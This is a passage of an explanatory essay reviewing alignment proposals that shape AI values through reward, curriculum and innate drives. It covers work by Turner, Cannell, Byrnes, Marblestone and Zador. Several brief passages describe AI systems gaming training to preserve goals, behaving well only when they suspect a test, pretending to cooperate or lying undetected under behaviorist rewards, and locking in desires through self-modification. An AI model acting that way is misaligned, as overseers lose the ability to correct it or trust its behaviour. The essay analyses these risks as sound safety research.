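The order matters because the reward could teach the system to value different things at different points. If the system had no concept of a diamond at stage 2, it might learn to value shiny things, or whatever was in front of it. The swapped objects are meant to make "diamond" the only simple concept that separates rewarded approaches from penalised ones. Stage 2 also has to come before the system understands that it is being trained. Otherwise it could avoid the sapphires just to get through training with some other goal intact, or come to value the reward itself.

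At stage 3, rewards strengthen whatever already guides the system's choices. If its main guide is an interest in diamonds, that interest grows, and concepts the system learns later are less likely to displace it. Turner expects the system to also value power, which is useful in many tasks, and to develop weaker interests in games, reward and human approval.

The reward rule in this plan is little more than "near a diamond or not". The developers specify the system's values mostly by choosing what it sees before any reward, which objects they swap in, and when. They make one change to the reward so that the system will want more diamonds and not just some. They offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average.

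Nobody has run this training. Turner calls it a story and says he made up many of its details, and he thought at the time that language models were a more likely route to advanced AI. One critic thought the training's fatal flaw was that it needs people to label every example correctly, which would be even harder with human values. Turner disagrees. He imagines people watching the system between 50 and 1,000 times, and thinks an occasional mistake would only slightly strengthen some irrelevant habit, such as turning around near a wall. This seems right about random mistakes, but it is less reassuring about consistent ones, because the system could learn those as a rule.

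A more basic doubt is whether early training influences a large network that much. One reader of the post argued that each update changes a larger network less, so the order of training might matter less as networks grow. But larger networks also train on more data, which could make up for this, and the reader was very uncertain. In the experiments with infant-like images, the right order beat a random one only narrowly. This doesn't settle the question, because Turner's proposal requires the order to determine what a system wants.

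Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022) that this training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, because a system trained only on diamonds would never learn to think well in general. Turner answered that the system could first learn human-level skills by imitation, and that reward could then rearrange them into something better. He added that he had only been trying to tell any story at all that ends with the right values. He did quite well by that standard, since his story isn't obviously impossible, but it is far from a training plan.

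### Raising agents in a simulated world

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) puts even more weight on the environment. Cannell expects advanced AI to be brain-like, and thinks its objective, architecture and training data determine how it turns out. He argues that the objective and architecture will be much the same in any highly intelligent system, so developers' main means of control is the data. This argument for relying on the data fails if many different objectives are compatible with high intelligence.

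Cannell proposes letting agents grow up in "simboxes", simulated worlds in which they have to cooperate and compete with other agents to survive. To predict what the others will do, an agent has to learn what they want. So Cannell thinks a social upbringing will teach an agent what others value, and that the difficulty is getting it to care about those values. Its motivation has to connect to the part of its network that represents what others want, and nobody knows in advance where that part will be. This is the problem Turner raised about the genome and the concept of death, but Cannell thinks evolution solved it.

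He calls the solution proxy matching. Genes build a simple circuit that responds very roughly to the right thing. At some stage of development, a circuit in the learning part of the brain starts to be active at the same times as the simple one, and the brain connects the two. The innate drive can then use the learned circuit, which keeps improving. In imprinting, for example, a newly hatched bird becomes attached to whatever it sees moving around at the right age, so a gosling that first sees a person may follow the person. The innate part can be simple because it only has to pick out the right learned circuit at one moment, but it will pick out the wrong one if early experience is too unusual.

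Agents in a simbox would start out selfish. Their first drive would be empowerment, which formally means maximising the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes. In practice, the agent seeks situations in which its actions make a large difference to what happens next, which encourages it to explore and pick up skills. The designers would then use proxy matching to hand control to a second drive, to help others get what they want. Unlike evolution, they could also find the relevant circuit in one trained agent and use a trimmed copy as the innate proxy in the next. Cannell admits that the timing of the handover is tricky, since an agent that gains a lot of power before it happens would be dangerous.

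The simulated world's main purpose is to test agents, though the proposal sounds like a plan to bring them up well. Human judges would score each agent's altruism but never show agents the scores, so the agents couldn't learn to please the judges. An agent that suspected it was in a test might behave well for that reason alone, so the worlds would have magic instead of computers and other technology, and preferably no religion that promises a reward for kindness. In one final test, an agent that has won great power would choose between keeping it and dying to bring back everyone else.

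In Cannell's proposal, agents learn what others want from early experience, while a change of drive, which is closer to reward, is supposed to make them care. Cannell describes the proposal as a design sketch, and it is untested. It also doesn't suit language models trained on internet text, because they already know what a simulation is. Cannell says developers shouldn't try to test systems that know this much in a simbox (a simulated test world). A world simple enough to keep agents from learning that it is simulated may also be too simple to show how they would behave in ours.

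### Human-like drives first, then people

In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk and three co-authors consider AI systems that imitate the essential computations of the brain. They argue that reasoning about these systems as if they were human, which people usually warn against, is appropriate and even crucial. They propose that designers first install basic drives like those that make people seek company, and then raise the system among people.

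They suggest that social drives may be essential for the system to develop its abilities, as well as a starting point for making it friendly. Human children learn most of what they know from other people, partly because they want to be around them. If the same is true of brain-like AI, a developer who left out the social drives to save effort would end up with a less capable system. That link between social drives and capability would be very convenient for safety. But a system might need only enough interest in people to learn from them, which is less than caring about them.

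In this proposal, the drives supply the concern for people, and upbringing turns it into particular values and skills. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and one co-author has since decided that the proposal isn't enough. He doubts that designers will manage to copy human social instincts, which are hard to reverse-engineer. He also thinks people behave well largely because of the societies they live in, which an AI system wouldn't share, and he cites slavery and genocide as evidence of what human instincts allow.

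Researchers have continued to develop both halves of the idea. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of advanced AI should draw much more on knowledge of animals and humans, the only existing examples of general intelligence. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how social drives might be written into the code of a brain-like system, and shows why drives alone don't determine what the system will value. A child might take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children do, or because the child loved the films and the interest became part of how they see themselves. Both children could pass the same quiz, but the first would probably lose interest sooner if the older children moved on to something else. Byrnes also objects to relying on upbringing without the right drives.

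### Copying the process that produces human values

If human values come from drives and experience together, the obvious plan is to copy both and give an AI system something like a human childhood. Shard theorists haven't tried this, although Pope made what sounds like an argument for it in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He compares two ways of copying a painting. A photograph matches the colours more exactly, but a painter copying it by hand also reproduces some of the brushwork's texture and the smell of the paint. The painter's copy is safer if you don't know which features of the painting matter. Because we don't fully know what our values are, Pope thinks the best way to give them to an AI system is to copy, as far as possible, the process that produced them in us.

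Pope thinks that AI developers have already copied much of how the brain learns. In his view, a brain gains most of its abilities by learning to predict sensory input, and a relatively small amount of reward directs those abilities. Developers similarly train a language model first to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then with a small amount of reward. Pope welcomed a 2023 experiment that brought human preferences into pretraining itself, because people also receive rewards during childhood, not only after it. On this view, pretraining is already a kind of childhood for a language model, and developers would do better to adjust it than to imitate a human one.

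The painting comparison seems to me to count against stopping there, however.

Human values might depend on growing up small and dependent, among people who care whether you behave well. Pope himself says that feedback from other people shapes which of our wishes we come to endorse. Text contains many descriptions of that feedback, but a model that learns to predict the descriptions doesn't receive the feedback itself.

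### Shaping the data on purpose

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that developers already try to align AI systems mainly by shaping their training data, without understanding how this works. They count nearly all current methods as data shaping, including training on selected examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences supply a reward. This report classes the second method as using a reward function. Because the paper's main argument applies to both methods, it gives weaker support for replacing reward with experience than its title suggests.

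The argument is that many different networks can do equally well in training and then behave differently in new situations. Patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and these structures determine how it behaves later. Even if the data rules out every wrong answer, training may settle on a simpler rule that is slightly less accurate. For example, an honest assistant has to handle many exceptions and fine distinctions, while "say what people like to hear" might fit most of the examples and be much simpler.

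Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make this precise with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks generalise. Suppose that one solution is simple and misaligned, and another is complex and aligned. The theory assigns each a cost that depends on the number of training examples, *n*:

cost ≈ loss × *n* + complexity × log *n*

Loss is the average error per example, and the theory has its own measure of complexity. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable one. The simple solution therefore wins as long as

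*n* ÷ log *n* < (extra complexity of the aligned solution) ÷ (extra loss of the simple one)

If the aligned solution has 10 more units of complexity and the simple one has 0.001 more loss per example, training favors the simple solution until there are about 117,000 examples, and the aligned one after that. This threshold depends on how often the two solutions disagree. If the simple solution fails only in rare situations, its extra loss is tiny and the threshold is very large.

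The formula describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible networks by probability. Real training doesn't work that way, but there is some evidence that it behaves similarly. In an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, small networks first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one that fitted the training data better. The complex solution had memorised the data and only the simple one generalised, so a preference for simplicity can help the developer as well as hinder them.

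The paper and Turner's diamond story differ most on this point. Turner relies on "diamond" being a simple concept that the system already has, so that the easiest rule for it to learn is the intended one. Human values are harder to pick out, and he accepts that the story would be harder to tell about them. A designer who wanted honesty would have to anticipate every simple substitute, including flattery and never getting caught, and provide swapped examples for each.

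Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want developers to learn to do this deliberately, which they call patterning. A developer would know which patterns a dataset contains, which structures they produce in the network, and how those structures affect the network's behaviour. Researchers are a long way from this. Developers can turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but a little further training can undo the safety training, which suggests that the changes are shallow. The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment, but researchers have since tested directly whether pretraining text affects how a model behaves after later training.

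The method also assumes that the developer writes the data, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect future systems to do much more of their learning by acting, which would leave the developer with less control.

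## The view that reward sets values and experience fills in the details

When a learner chooses its own actions, its wants affect what it experiences next. Steven Byrnes therefore traces values mainly to the reward function and only secondarily to experience. He argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. Someone who had grown up in another country would have different friends and ambitions, but would probably still want friends and other people's respect.

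### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve only with experience. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that do, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of what it does. In his post *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires. One of its many specific rules is roughly that when the body is short of food, it should produce hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, slow growth and fertility, and dull pain.

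Some of these rules work without any learning. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead because the shape may be a bird, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience would probably be killed first. Other rules produce signals that train the learning subsystem, the most important of which is reward. On this account, the cortex learns in similar ways in squirrels and people, but squirrels are rewarded for burying nuts and people for social status.

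The steering subsystem needs its own senses because genes can't specify in advance which neurons in the visual cortex, if any, will come to respond to expanding dark shapes. Turner made the same argument about the concept of death. Byrnes thinks this need for separate senses is why mammals have a second visual system, the superior colliculus, which detects crude cues such as sudden movement and face-like patterns.

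Byrnes admits that his picture looks a bit like the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which a mammal's brain sits on top of a reptile's. He keeps the division into two parts but drops the evolutionary story, since the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both. The claim about learning from scratch is still controversial. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), his summary of the January revisions, Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker among those who would strongly disagree, because they think the cortex contains specialised innate machinery.

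The same summary gives several reasons for tracing every desire to the steering subsystem. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward and plans ahead, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero, and would never come to pursue a goal such as justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise parenting and sociability, as others organise aggression. Byrnes expects the same to be true of people.

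The MuZero argument shows that this kind of learner needs some reward, but not how many kinds of reward it needs. A single strong drive for approval, in a culture that approves of justice, might produce a desire for justice even if nothing in the genes concerned fairness. Byrnes could accept this, since the desire would still depend on a drive, but most of the desire's content would come from the culture.

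### How innate circuits come to respond to learned concepts

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, describes the main difficulty for this view in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. If he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, he feels ashamed. The shame presumably comes from the steering subsystem, which contains no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Turner concluded from problems like this that genes don't refer to such concepts at all. Byrnes thinks genes can refer to them indirectly.

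His solution is the thought assessor, a circuit in the learning subsystem that learns to predict one particular thing the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explained it with spiders when he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025):

1. Something small, dark and fast moves towards a child. The superior colliculus detects it, and the steering subsystem triggers a flinch and a negative reward.
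2. A thought assessor receives the flinch as its training signal. It adjusts its connections so that whatever was active in the brain a moment earlier would have predicted the flinch. Connections that help with the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
3. The child's cortex has meanwhile learned what a spider is. The neurons for this concept respond to the sight of a spider and also to the word, and they are often active just before a flinch, so the assessor comes to rely on them.
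4. Somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." The superior colliculus has detected nothing, but the assessor predicts a flinch. The steering subsystem reacts to the prediction, and the child shudders.

A sentence now triggers an innate reaction, even though the genes contain nothing about language. The genes only had to specify which signal to predict and which parts of the brain the predictor could draw on.

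Byrnes supposes that a human brain has hundreds or thousands of thought assessors, which predict signals such as goosebumps, tears and the taste of salt. One of them predicts valence, his word for how good or bad a thought is overall. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information from the body. If the result is good, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is bad, another thought replaces it. For example, if someone thinks of going to the gym and then of going to the café, the thought that the steering subsystem rates higher persists.

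The steering subsystem can also override the prediction of valence. In one experiment, rats learned that a certain cue came before an unpleasantly salty liquid. When their bodies later ran short of salt, they became keen on the cue, even though they had not tasted the liquid since the shortage began. On Byrnes's account, one assessor predicted something bad and another predicted salt, and the steering subsystem gave the salt prediction more weight because of the shortage.

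The predictions have to feed into the reward itself, not just into the animal's choices. Byrnes (2025) explains why in *Reward Function Design*. If only the sight of a spider triggers a negative reward, a child who sees one and shuts her eyes feels better, and after enough repetitions she learns that a hidden spider is nothing to worry about. If the thought of a nearby spider triggers the negative reward too, she keeps avoiding spiders she can't see. Byrnes thinks sympathy works the same way, which would explain how someone can feel bad about the suffering of a friend in another city.

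This resembles proxy matching in Cannell's proposal, where a crude innate circuit picks out a better learned one. In that proposal the brain makes the connection at a particular stage of development, whereas thought assessors keep learning throughout life. The difference matters a lot for upbringing, because a bird that imprints on a person is stuck with the mistake, while a thought assessor that relied on the wrong neurons would be corrected every time its prediction failed.

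It is not yet clear whether thought assessors exist. Byrnes expects researchers to find them mainly in and around the striatum. The best evidence that Marblestone cites for the general arrangement comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns associations. This shows that a brain can train many predictors with separate signals, but it doesn't explain how a person comes to feel embarrassed in front of a scientist. Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and says it's hard to tell exactly what the next experiment should be.

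### Laughter and play

Byrnes works out one example in more detail in *A Theory of Laughter*, last revised in December 2024. It starts from the idea that play is practice for dangerous situations. A squirrel pup that has spent hours chasing its siblings will do better when something chases it in earnest. The pup plays because an innate drive makes play enjoyable, not because it knows it is practising.

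Play-fighting is risky because one animal may mistake it for a real fight. Many species therefore have signals that mean "this is play", such as a dog's bow or the ultrasonic chirps of tickled rats, and Byrnes believes human laughter is another. This part of the theory is old and doesn't depend on his ideas about the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* discusses the view that humour evolved from mock-aggressive play in apes.

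His own contribution is a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which combines three inputs:

- There is some evidence of danger, of the kind that would normally raise the heart rate.
- There is stronger evidence of safety.
- The animal is in a social situation.

When all of these hold, the animal gives its play signal and feels more energetic and less worried. Tickling fits this account. An unexpected touch on the neck is startling because the neck is easy to injure, but a friend's presence is evidence of safety. People can't tickle themselves because their own hands don't startle them. They also wouldn't laugh if a stranger touched their neck in a dark street, because the evidence of danger would be stronger than the evidence of safety.

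Byrnes proposes that babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo while adults laugh at remarks because thought assessors learn to predict danger and safety from increasingly abstract situations. A slightly awkward conversation among friends can then meet the same conditions for laughter as a play-fight. The psychologist Robert Provine had assistants record what people said just before somebody laughed. The comments included "Can I join you?", and the assistants judged only 10–20% of them even remotely funny.

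The circuit also affects which experiences a young animal learns from. If the feelings that come with laughter are pleasant, the animal will look for situations that are a little frightening but basically safe, which are good for practice. As a pup gets used to one game, it will find that game less startling, so the same rule would lead it to a slightly rougher one. A fixed innate rule could therefore produce a changing curriculum without the genes specifying a schedule.

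Byrnes can't say which neurons make up the circuit and thinks nobody has studied them yet, but Marblestone writes that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats. A Gresham College lecture places the coordination of laughing in the brainstem and the interpretation of humour in the prefrontal cortex, which matches the division into subsystems. But according to *No Laughing (Gray) Matter*, people who have seizures of laughter often have damage either in the hypothalamus or at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes, so the medical evidence doesn't single out the steering subsystem. The theory is also rather flexible. Byrnes says a critic could fairly accuse him of special pleading if he answered a counterexample by saying that the circuit is oversimplified or that "danger" isn't quite the right word.

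### Marblestone's version

Byrnes writes mostly about drives, while Marblestone is interested in all the signals that train a brain. He divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals, and thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. Developers usually train a network with one simple loss function, a formula that measures its errors, such as how badly it predicted the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many loss functions for different areas of the brain, and that they switch on at different stages of development. He told Patel that this amounts to "generating a specific curriculum" for what each area has to learn.

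Evolution can't just reward survival or reproduction, because the signal would arrive too late to teach the animal anything. It has to reward intermediate things, such as warmth, exploration, a parent's face or a first attempt at eye contact. Marblestone thinks the need to reach eye contact and language explains much of what happens in the first couple of years of life.

This version fits the genomic bottleneck well. A rule such as "if something small and dark is moving quickly towards the body, flinch" is short, and Patel suggested that a thousand such rules would take up little space in a genome. The cortex also takes little information to describe, since much the same structure repeats across it. Most of the genome's information about the brain would then specify the steering subsystem. Consistent with this, a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate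 number of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone's explanation is that neurons can only form the right connections without learning if they carry different molecular labels, so innate circuits need many kinds of cell.

However, the same regions also control breathing, body temperature and many reflexes, which would need specialised cells even if the regions trained nothing. The number of cell types suggests that evolution put a lot of detail into these regions, but it can't show how much of that detail consists of training signals or at what stages the signals switch on.

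"Curriculum" also means something different in this view. An infant could see hands from the first day but start learning about them only when the relevant signal became active, so what it learned from would change while its surroundings stayed the same. Marblestone describes the mover detector of Ullman and colleagues as a teaching signal of this kind. The detector could equally be called a way of selecting data, so in this case the two views describe the same mechanism in different words. They disagree more seriously about behaviour that changes what the animal encounters.

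### What drives the behaviour that generates the data

On the data-first view, evolution gives an animal the right experiences instead of specifying what it should learn. Byrnes's framework suggests in reply that the steering subsystem produces this curriculum, because its reflexes and rewards drive the looking, exploring and playing through which animals get those experiences. A kitten and a baby in the same living room will have quite different experiences because different things attract them.

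*Two subsystems* applies this to the newborn's interest in faces. Byrnes lists a drive to attend to faces and speech, along with curiosity, among the things a steering subsystem may need for an animal to become intelligent at all. He doubts that curiosity would be enough, because a system that was only curious might look for deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and never attend to people.

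The reply seems right about play and exploration, but it shows less about the newborn's gaze than it appears to. A reflex that turns the eyes towards a face doesn't reward the infant, and it counts in Byrnes's favour only because he includes reflexes in the steering subsystem along with rewards. A developer could replace the reflex with a collection of videos full of faces and leave the reward function alone. Other parts of an infant's curriculum, such as retinal waves and the few cups in the house, come from outside the steering subsystem. Parents also contribute by holding their faces near the baby, though Byrnes could answer that the parents' drives make them do it.

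Byrnes also thinks that the drives for curiosity and attention may be necessary only early in training, because a system that already knows a lot will look for new information whenever it needs some. This concession helps the data view, because a drive that a developer can switch off once it is no longer needed is much like a stage in a curriculum.

Byrnes puts social instincts such as guilt, compassion and a sense of fairness in a different category. He doesn't think intelligence requires them, because he has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood the world perfectly well without the usual social instincts. Jilk and his co-authors hoped that developers would need social drives to make a system capable. If Byrnes is right, developers can leave these drives out and still get a capable system, and he expects them to do so by default.

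### What songbirds do when they practise

A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song, then practices it thousands of times. Its brain compares each note it sings with that memory, and dopamine neurons signal whether the note came out closer to it or further from it. Marblestone describes this as one of the best-understood cases of reinforcement learning in an animal.

Practice produces the data, and the dopamine signal grades it. We can tell the two apart because the grading depends on whether the bird is alone. The feedback is sharp when it sings alone, but when it sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the bird sings the song as it currently knows it. The bird sings and hears itself in both cases but learns mainly from singing alone, so experience by itself isn't enough for it to improve.

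The babbling of deaf infants shows a similar separation, since they have the urge to practise but cannot hear how well they are doing.

Reward alone doesn't set a songbird's values, because the standard its song is graded against comes from experience. The innate goal is something like "sing, and get closer to the song you remember", so two birds with the same genes and different tutors would be rewarded for different notes. Marblestone infers that the bird's brain first builds something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's, then uses it to train the singing.

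Birdsong learning may be the most encouraging case so far for someone who wants to specify values through experience. The designer writes a short rule that tells the system to match an example, and then chooses the example. But the method works only for a learner that already has the rule. A bird of another species in the next cage could hear the same song all day without trying to copy it. It is also unclear whether the bird that learns the song values it for its own sake or is just getting good at singing it.

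### Raising an AI system in a loving family

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to plans for raising a brain-like AGI. His preferred summary, which he calls somewhat oversimplified, is that appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals. People often suggest that life experience alone would be enough, and that developers could just raise the system in a loving human family.

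Byrnes says nobody would expect this kind of upbringing to work on a rock. Some families have tried it with wolves and chimpanzees, providing affection, attention and firm boundaries from birth, and these attempts often end in a serious injury.

The rock is a poor test because it can't learn anything. Wolves and chimpanzees can learn, but not everything a child can, so their failure might be due to ability rather than drives. Dogs make a better comparison. They descend from wolves, but the same household will usually raise a puppy into a good pet and may raise a wolf cub into a dangerous animal. The obvious difference is that many generations of breeding have changed what dogs are innately inclined to do. But dogs also need a good upbringing to become good pets.

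Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the general argument years earlier in a blog post on the "detached lever fallacy". In his example, someone sees a lever make a machine fly, breaks it off, attaches it to his own machine and expects to take off. The lever only worked because of the machinery behind it. Loving parenting is like the lever, because children respond to kindness and discipline by growing up a certain way only because natural selection built that response into them over millions of years of life in tribes. An AI system that only wanted to make paperclips would lack that response, so a loving upbringing would not change its goal.

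Yudkowsky also claims that making a system nice unconditionally is easier than making it become nice if its parents are kind but strict. A designer who builds in the conditional response has to decide which treatment should lead to which character, and could build in the character directly. This argument is persuasive if programmers have to write the response by hand. It's less clear for a system that learns, because the songbird's rule is conditional in the same way and is probably much shorter than a description of the finished song. Whether a rule like "become like the people who treat you well" would be simpler than a description of good character depends on how hard it is to define "people" and "treat you well" for a system that doesn't have those concepts yet.

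Byrnes's argument is about systems that learn mainly from reward, as he thinks brains do. He sets aside language models because they get most of their abilities by imitating text.

### Why childhood might not last

In the January 2026 revision, Byrnes added a second argument against relying on upbringing. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after release, so its training environment would include both the childhood its developers chose and the real world, which they don't control.

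Byrnes compares them to parents, who often succeed in shaping how a child behaves at home. The child then grows up, moves to a distant city, and finds over the years that other habits and beliefs suit it better. Byrnes bases his claim about people on heritability research. For an AGI, he recommends starting from the assumption that childhood makes no difference in the long run, because the system will settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting work best for it, given its reward function and the world.

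In Turner's account of shard theory, by contrast, early rewards give a system an interest in diamonds, and the system then protects that interest. Byrnes starts by assuming that the reward function keeps operating, so an early interest that doesn't lead to reward will fade. They therefore disagree less about how values form than about whether later rewards can change a value that has already formed.

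Byrnes himself gives an example that supports Turner's view. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward system would score the drug highly, but because they never take it, that reward never changes what they want. Some people who are already addicted take medicines such as naltrexone, in effect editing their reward function to agree with their values. Byrnes uses the case to illustrate goal misgeneralization, since from the point of view of evolution, or of a programmer, the learner's goals don't match its reward function.

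### When childhood counts after all

Byrnes regards the assumption that childhood doesn't matter as a starting point, and he gives several reasons why it is too simple.

People who grow up in very different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. Severe neglect does lasting harm, as the Romanian orphanages showed. People might all drift towards whatever suited them if they had unlimited time and knew other cultures thoroughly, but their time is limited. Byrnes expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly, and its later reflections would not undo them. An AGI might also be able to change itself permanently more easily than a person can, because code is easier to edit than a brain. Doing so early could lock in the desires it had picked up in childhood. That childhood could also be so unlike any human one that human evidence about what fades and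 what lasts would not apply.

Byrnes gives a further reason in his work on how much developers should let rewards shape a system's desires. If the shaping goes on too long, the desires fit the reward function too closely, including its errors. For example, a system rewarded through human feedback might learn to kidnap people's families to get better feedback. Developers could stop the shaping at some point, or prevent only certain kinds of update. Byrnes thinks stopping all of it would be too crude, but more selective limits might help. But then what the system wants depends on the path it took, including what it encountered before the shaping stopped. He doesn't have a solution to this dilemma.

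The dilemma leaves curriculum designers a larger role than his starting assumption suggests. If reward can keep correcting a system's desires, the designer of its early curriculum has little lasting influence, while mistakes in the reward function have a lot. If the developers block that correction to avoid this, early experience has much more influence on what the system wants.

### Reward function design

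In December 2025 Byrnes called on researchers to build up a field of reward function design. The reward function is a tiny part of a system's code but has an enormous effect. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the signs, it will get better at losing, which in Othello takes different skills from winning. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

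One of his examples shows why the right reward is hard to write. Suppose the developers want honesty, so they penalise lying. They can only penalise the lies they notice, so in practice they are penalising getting caught. A system that sometimes lies undetected learns that doing so is fine. Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on what a system visibly does, and he argues that they will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate.

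Human social drives also seem to respond to thoughts. Someone who returns a lost wallet with nobody watching can imagine how a friend would see it and feel a little of the pride that the friend's approval would have brought. Byrnes thinks people do this thousands of times a day. If thought assessors produce this pride, a designer would want something similar in an AGI, which would require a reward function that can read parts of the system's thinking. Nobody knows how to write one that reliably makes a system care about people, and Byrnes allows that there may be no such function.

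He asks the field what code, training environment and other design choices would make a system care whether people live or die, and he doesn't claim that the reward function alone would be enough. He agrees with Jilk's group that the first step is to understand how human social instincts work, and that it is too early to say much about the right upbringing before then.

He still speculates that, given the right instincts, a loving human family would probably work, but slowly. He thinks a brain-like system might run a thousand times faster than a brain and get the equivalent of 20 years of experience in a week. But if its upbringing included 2,000 hours of real-time conversation with people, that alone would take 83 days. Developers who were in a hurry, or who weren't convinced by the family approach, would finish long before then. Ten copies of the system could speed this up by talking to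 ten people at once and then pooling what they had learned.

Byrnes would rather have the system learn mostly by watching. He believes that people from industrialised countries overestimate how much children learn from direct instruction, and he cites anthropological work that found active teaching to be rare in most cultures. An AGI could watch videos at high speed, and people could label the videos beforehand, marking in particular which characters deserve admiration. People tend to imitate those they admire and adopt their values. A parent can only hope that a teenager will admire the right people, but developers could perhaps set the system's attitude to each character directly. Choosing the videos alone wouldn't give them that much control.

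## The view that innate wiring does most of the work

Byrnes and the researchers who emphasise data agree that most of a mammal's brain learns what it knows during the animal's own life. Other scientists doubt this and think developmental rules build much of an animal's competence before it has any experience, so the animal needs neither a curriculum nor a reward to acquire that competence. If they are right, an infant's looking and babbling matter less than they seem to, and a designer might do better to copy the developmental rules.

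### Zador's argument against pure learning

Zador points out that researchers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one system to answer questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many. Many of his colleagues concluded that children learn mainly from unlabelled sights and sounds, using an algorithm nobody has discovered yet. Zador thinks that even a very good algorithm wouldn't be enough, because most animals have much less time than children. Many function well after a million seconds of life, or even a hundred thousand, which is little more than a day.

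He concludes that animals inherit much of their behaviour, and his best example is the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups fostered by the other species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The experiment rules out rearing as the source of the difference, but it doesn't show that the genes wire up a digging routine. Genes that made a long tunnel more satisfying to dig would give the same result, and Byrnes would count that satisfaction as reward.

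Zador also argues that natural selection favours innate ability. Suppose one species is born with 98% of its adult ability, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults end up equally good, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and they reproduce sooner. Learning is useful when it makes an animal more capable than its genes alone could. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the ability to make maps is innate, though the content of each map is learned.

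The argument is strongest for animals that must fend for themselves soon after birth. Zador accepts that humans are an outlier because we spend so long learning, and humans are the animals whose values a designer would most like to understand. His remark that artificial networks can't approach a four-year-old's use of language is out of date. Language models have since learned to write essays and computer programs from random starting weights, so a learner with enough data can do without innate wiring. But they needed far more words than any child hears, so his question about animals remains open.

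### A small genome for a large network

The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could presumably have given humans a bigger one. Zador suspects that a small genome is useful, because wiring rules that have to fit into little space are likely to be general ones. Shuvaev and colleagues built the genomic bottleneck algorithm to test ideas of this kind. It uses a small network, the "genome", to generate the connections of a large one:

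1. Every neuron in the large network gets a label made of binary digits, which loosely imitates the molecular tags on real neurons.
2. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.
3. The large network trains briefly on a task, such as reading digits, and its connections change.
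4. The small network trains to reproduce the changed connections from the labels alone. It has too few parameters to memorise them, so it has to find regularities.
5. The small network's approximations replace the large network's connections, and the cycle begins again from step 3. In the image experiments it ran 500 times.

Shuvaev and colleagues then tested the large network before it had any further training. Guessing would score 10% on both of these tasks.

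| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated connections for the digit task reduced the score to chance, so the ability depended on which neurons were connected, not just on the general mix of strong and weak connections.

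To the researchers' surprise, the photograph networks started with higher accuracy than ordinary ones but didn't learn any faster. The small network's wiring also didn't always help with a new task. Wiring for handwritten digits made a network slightly slower than a fresh one at learning to recognise clothes. Wiring for photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the trained connections did, with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. When they transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than from a random start. The early layers seem to hold features that are useful for most images, while the last ones are specific to the original task.

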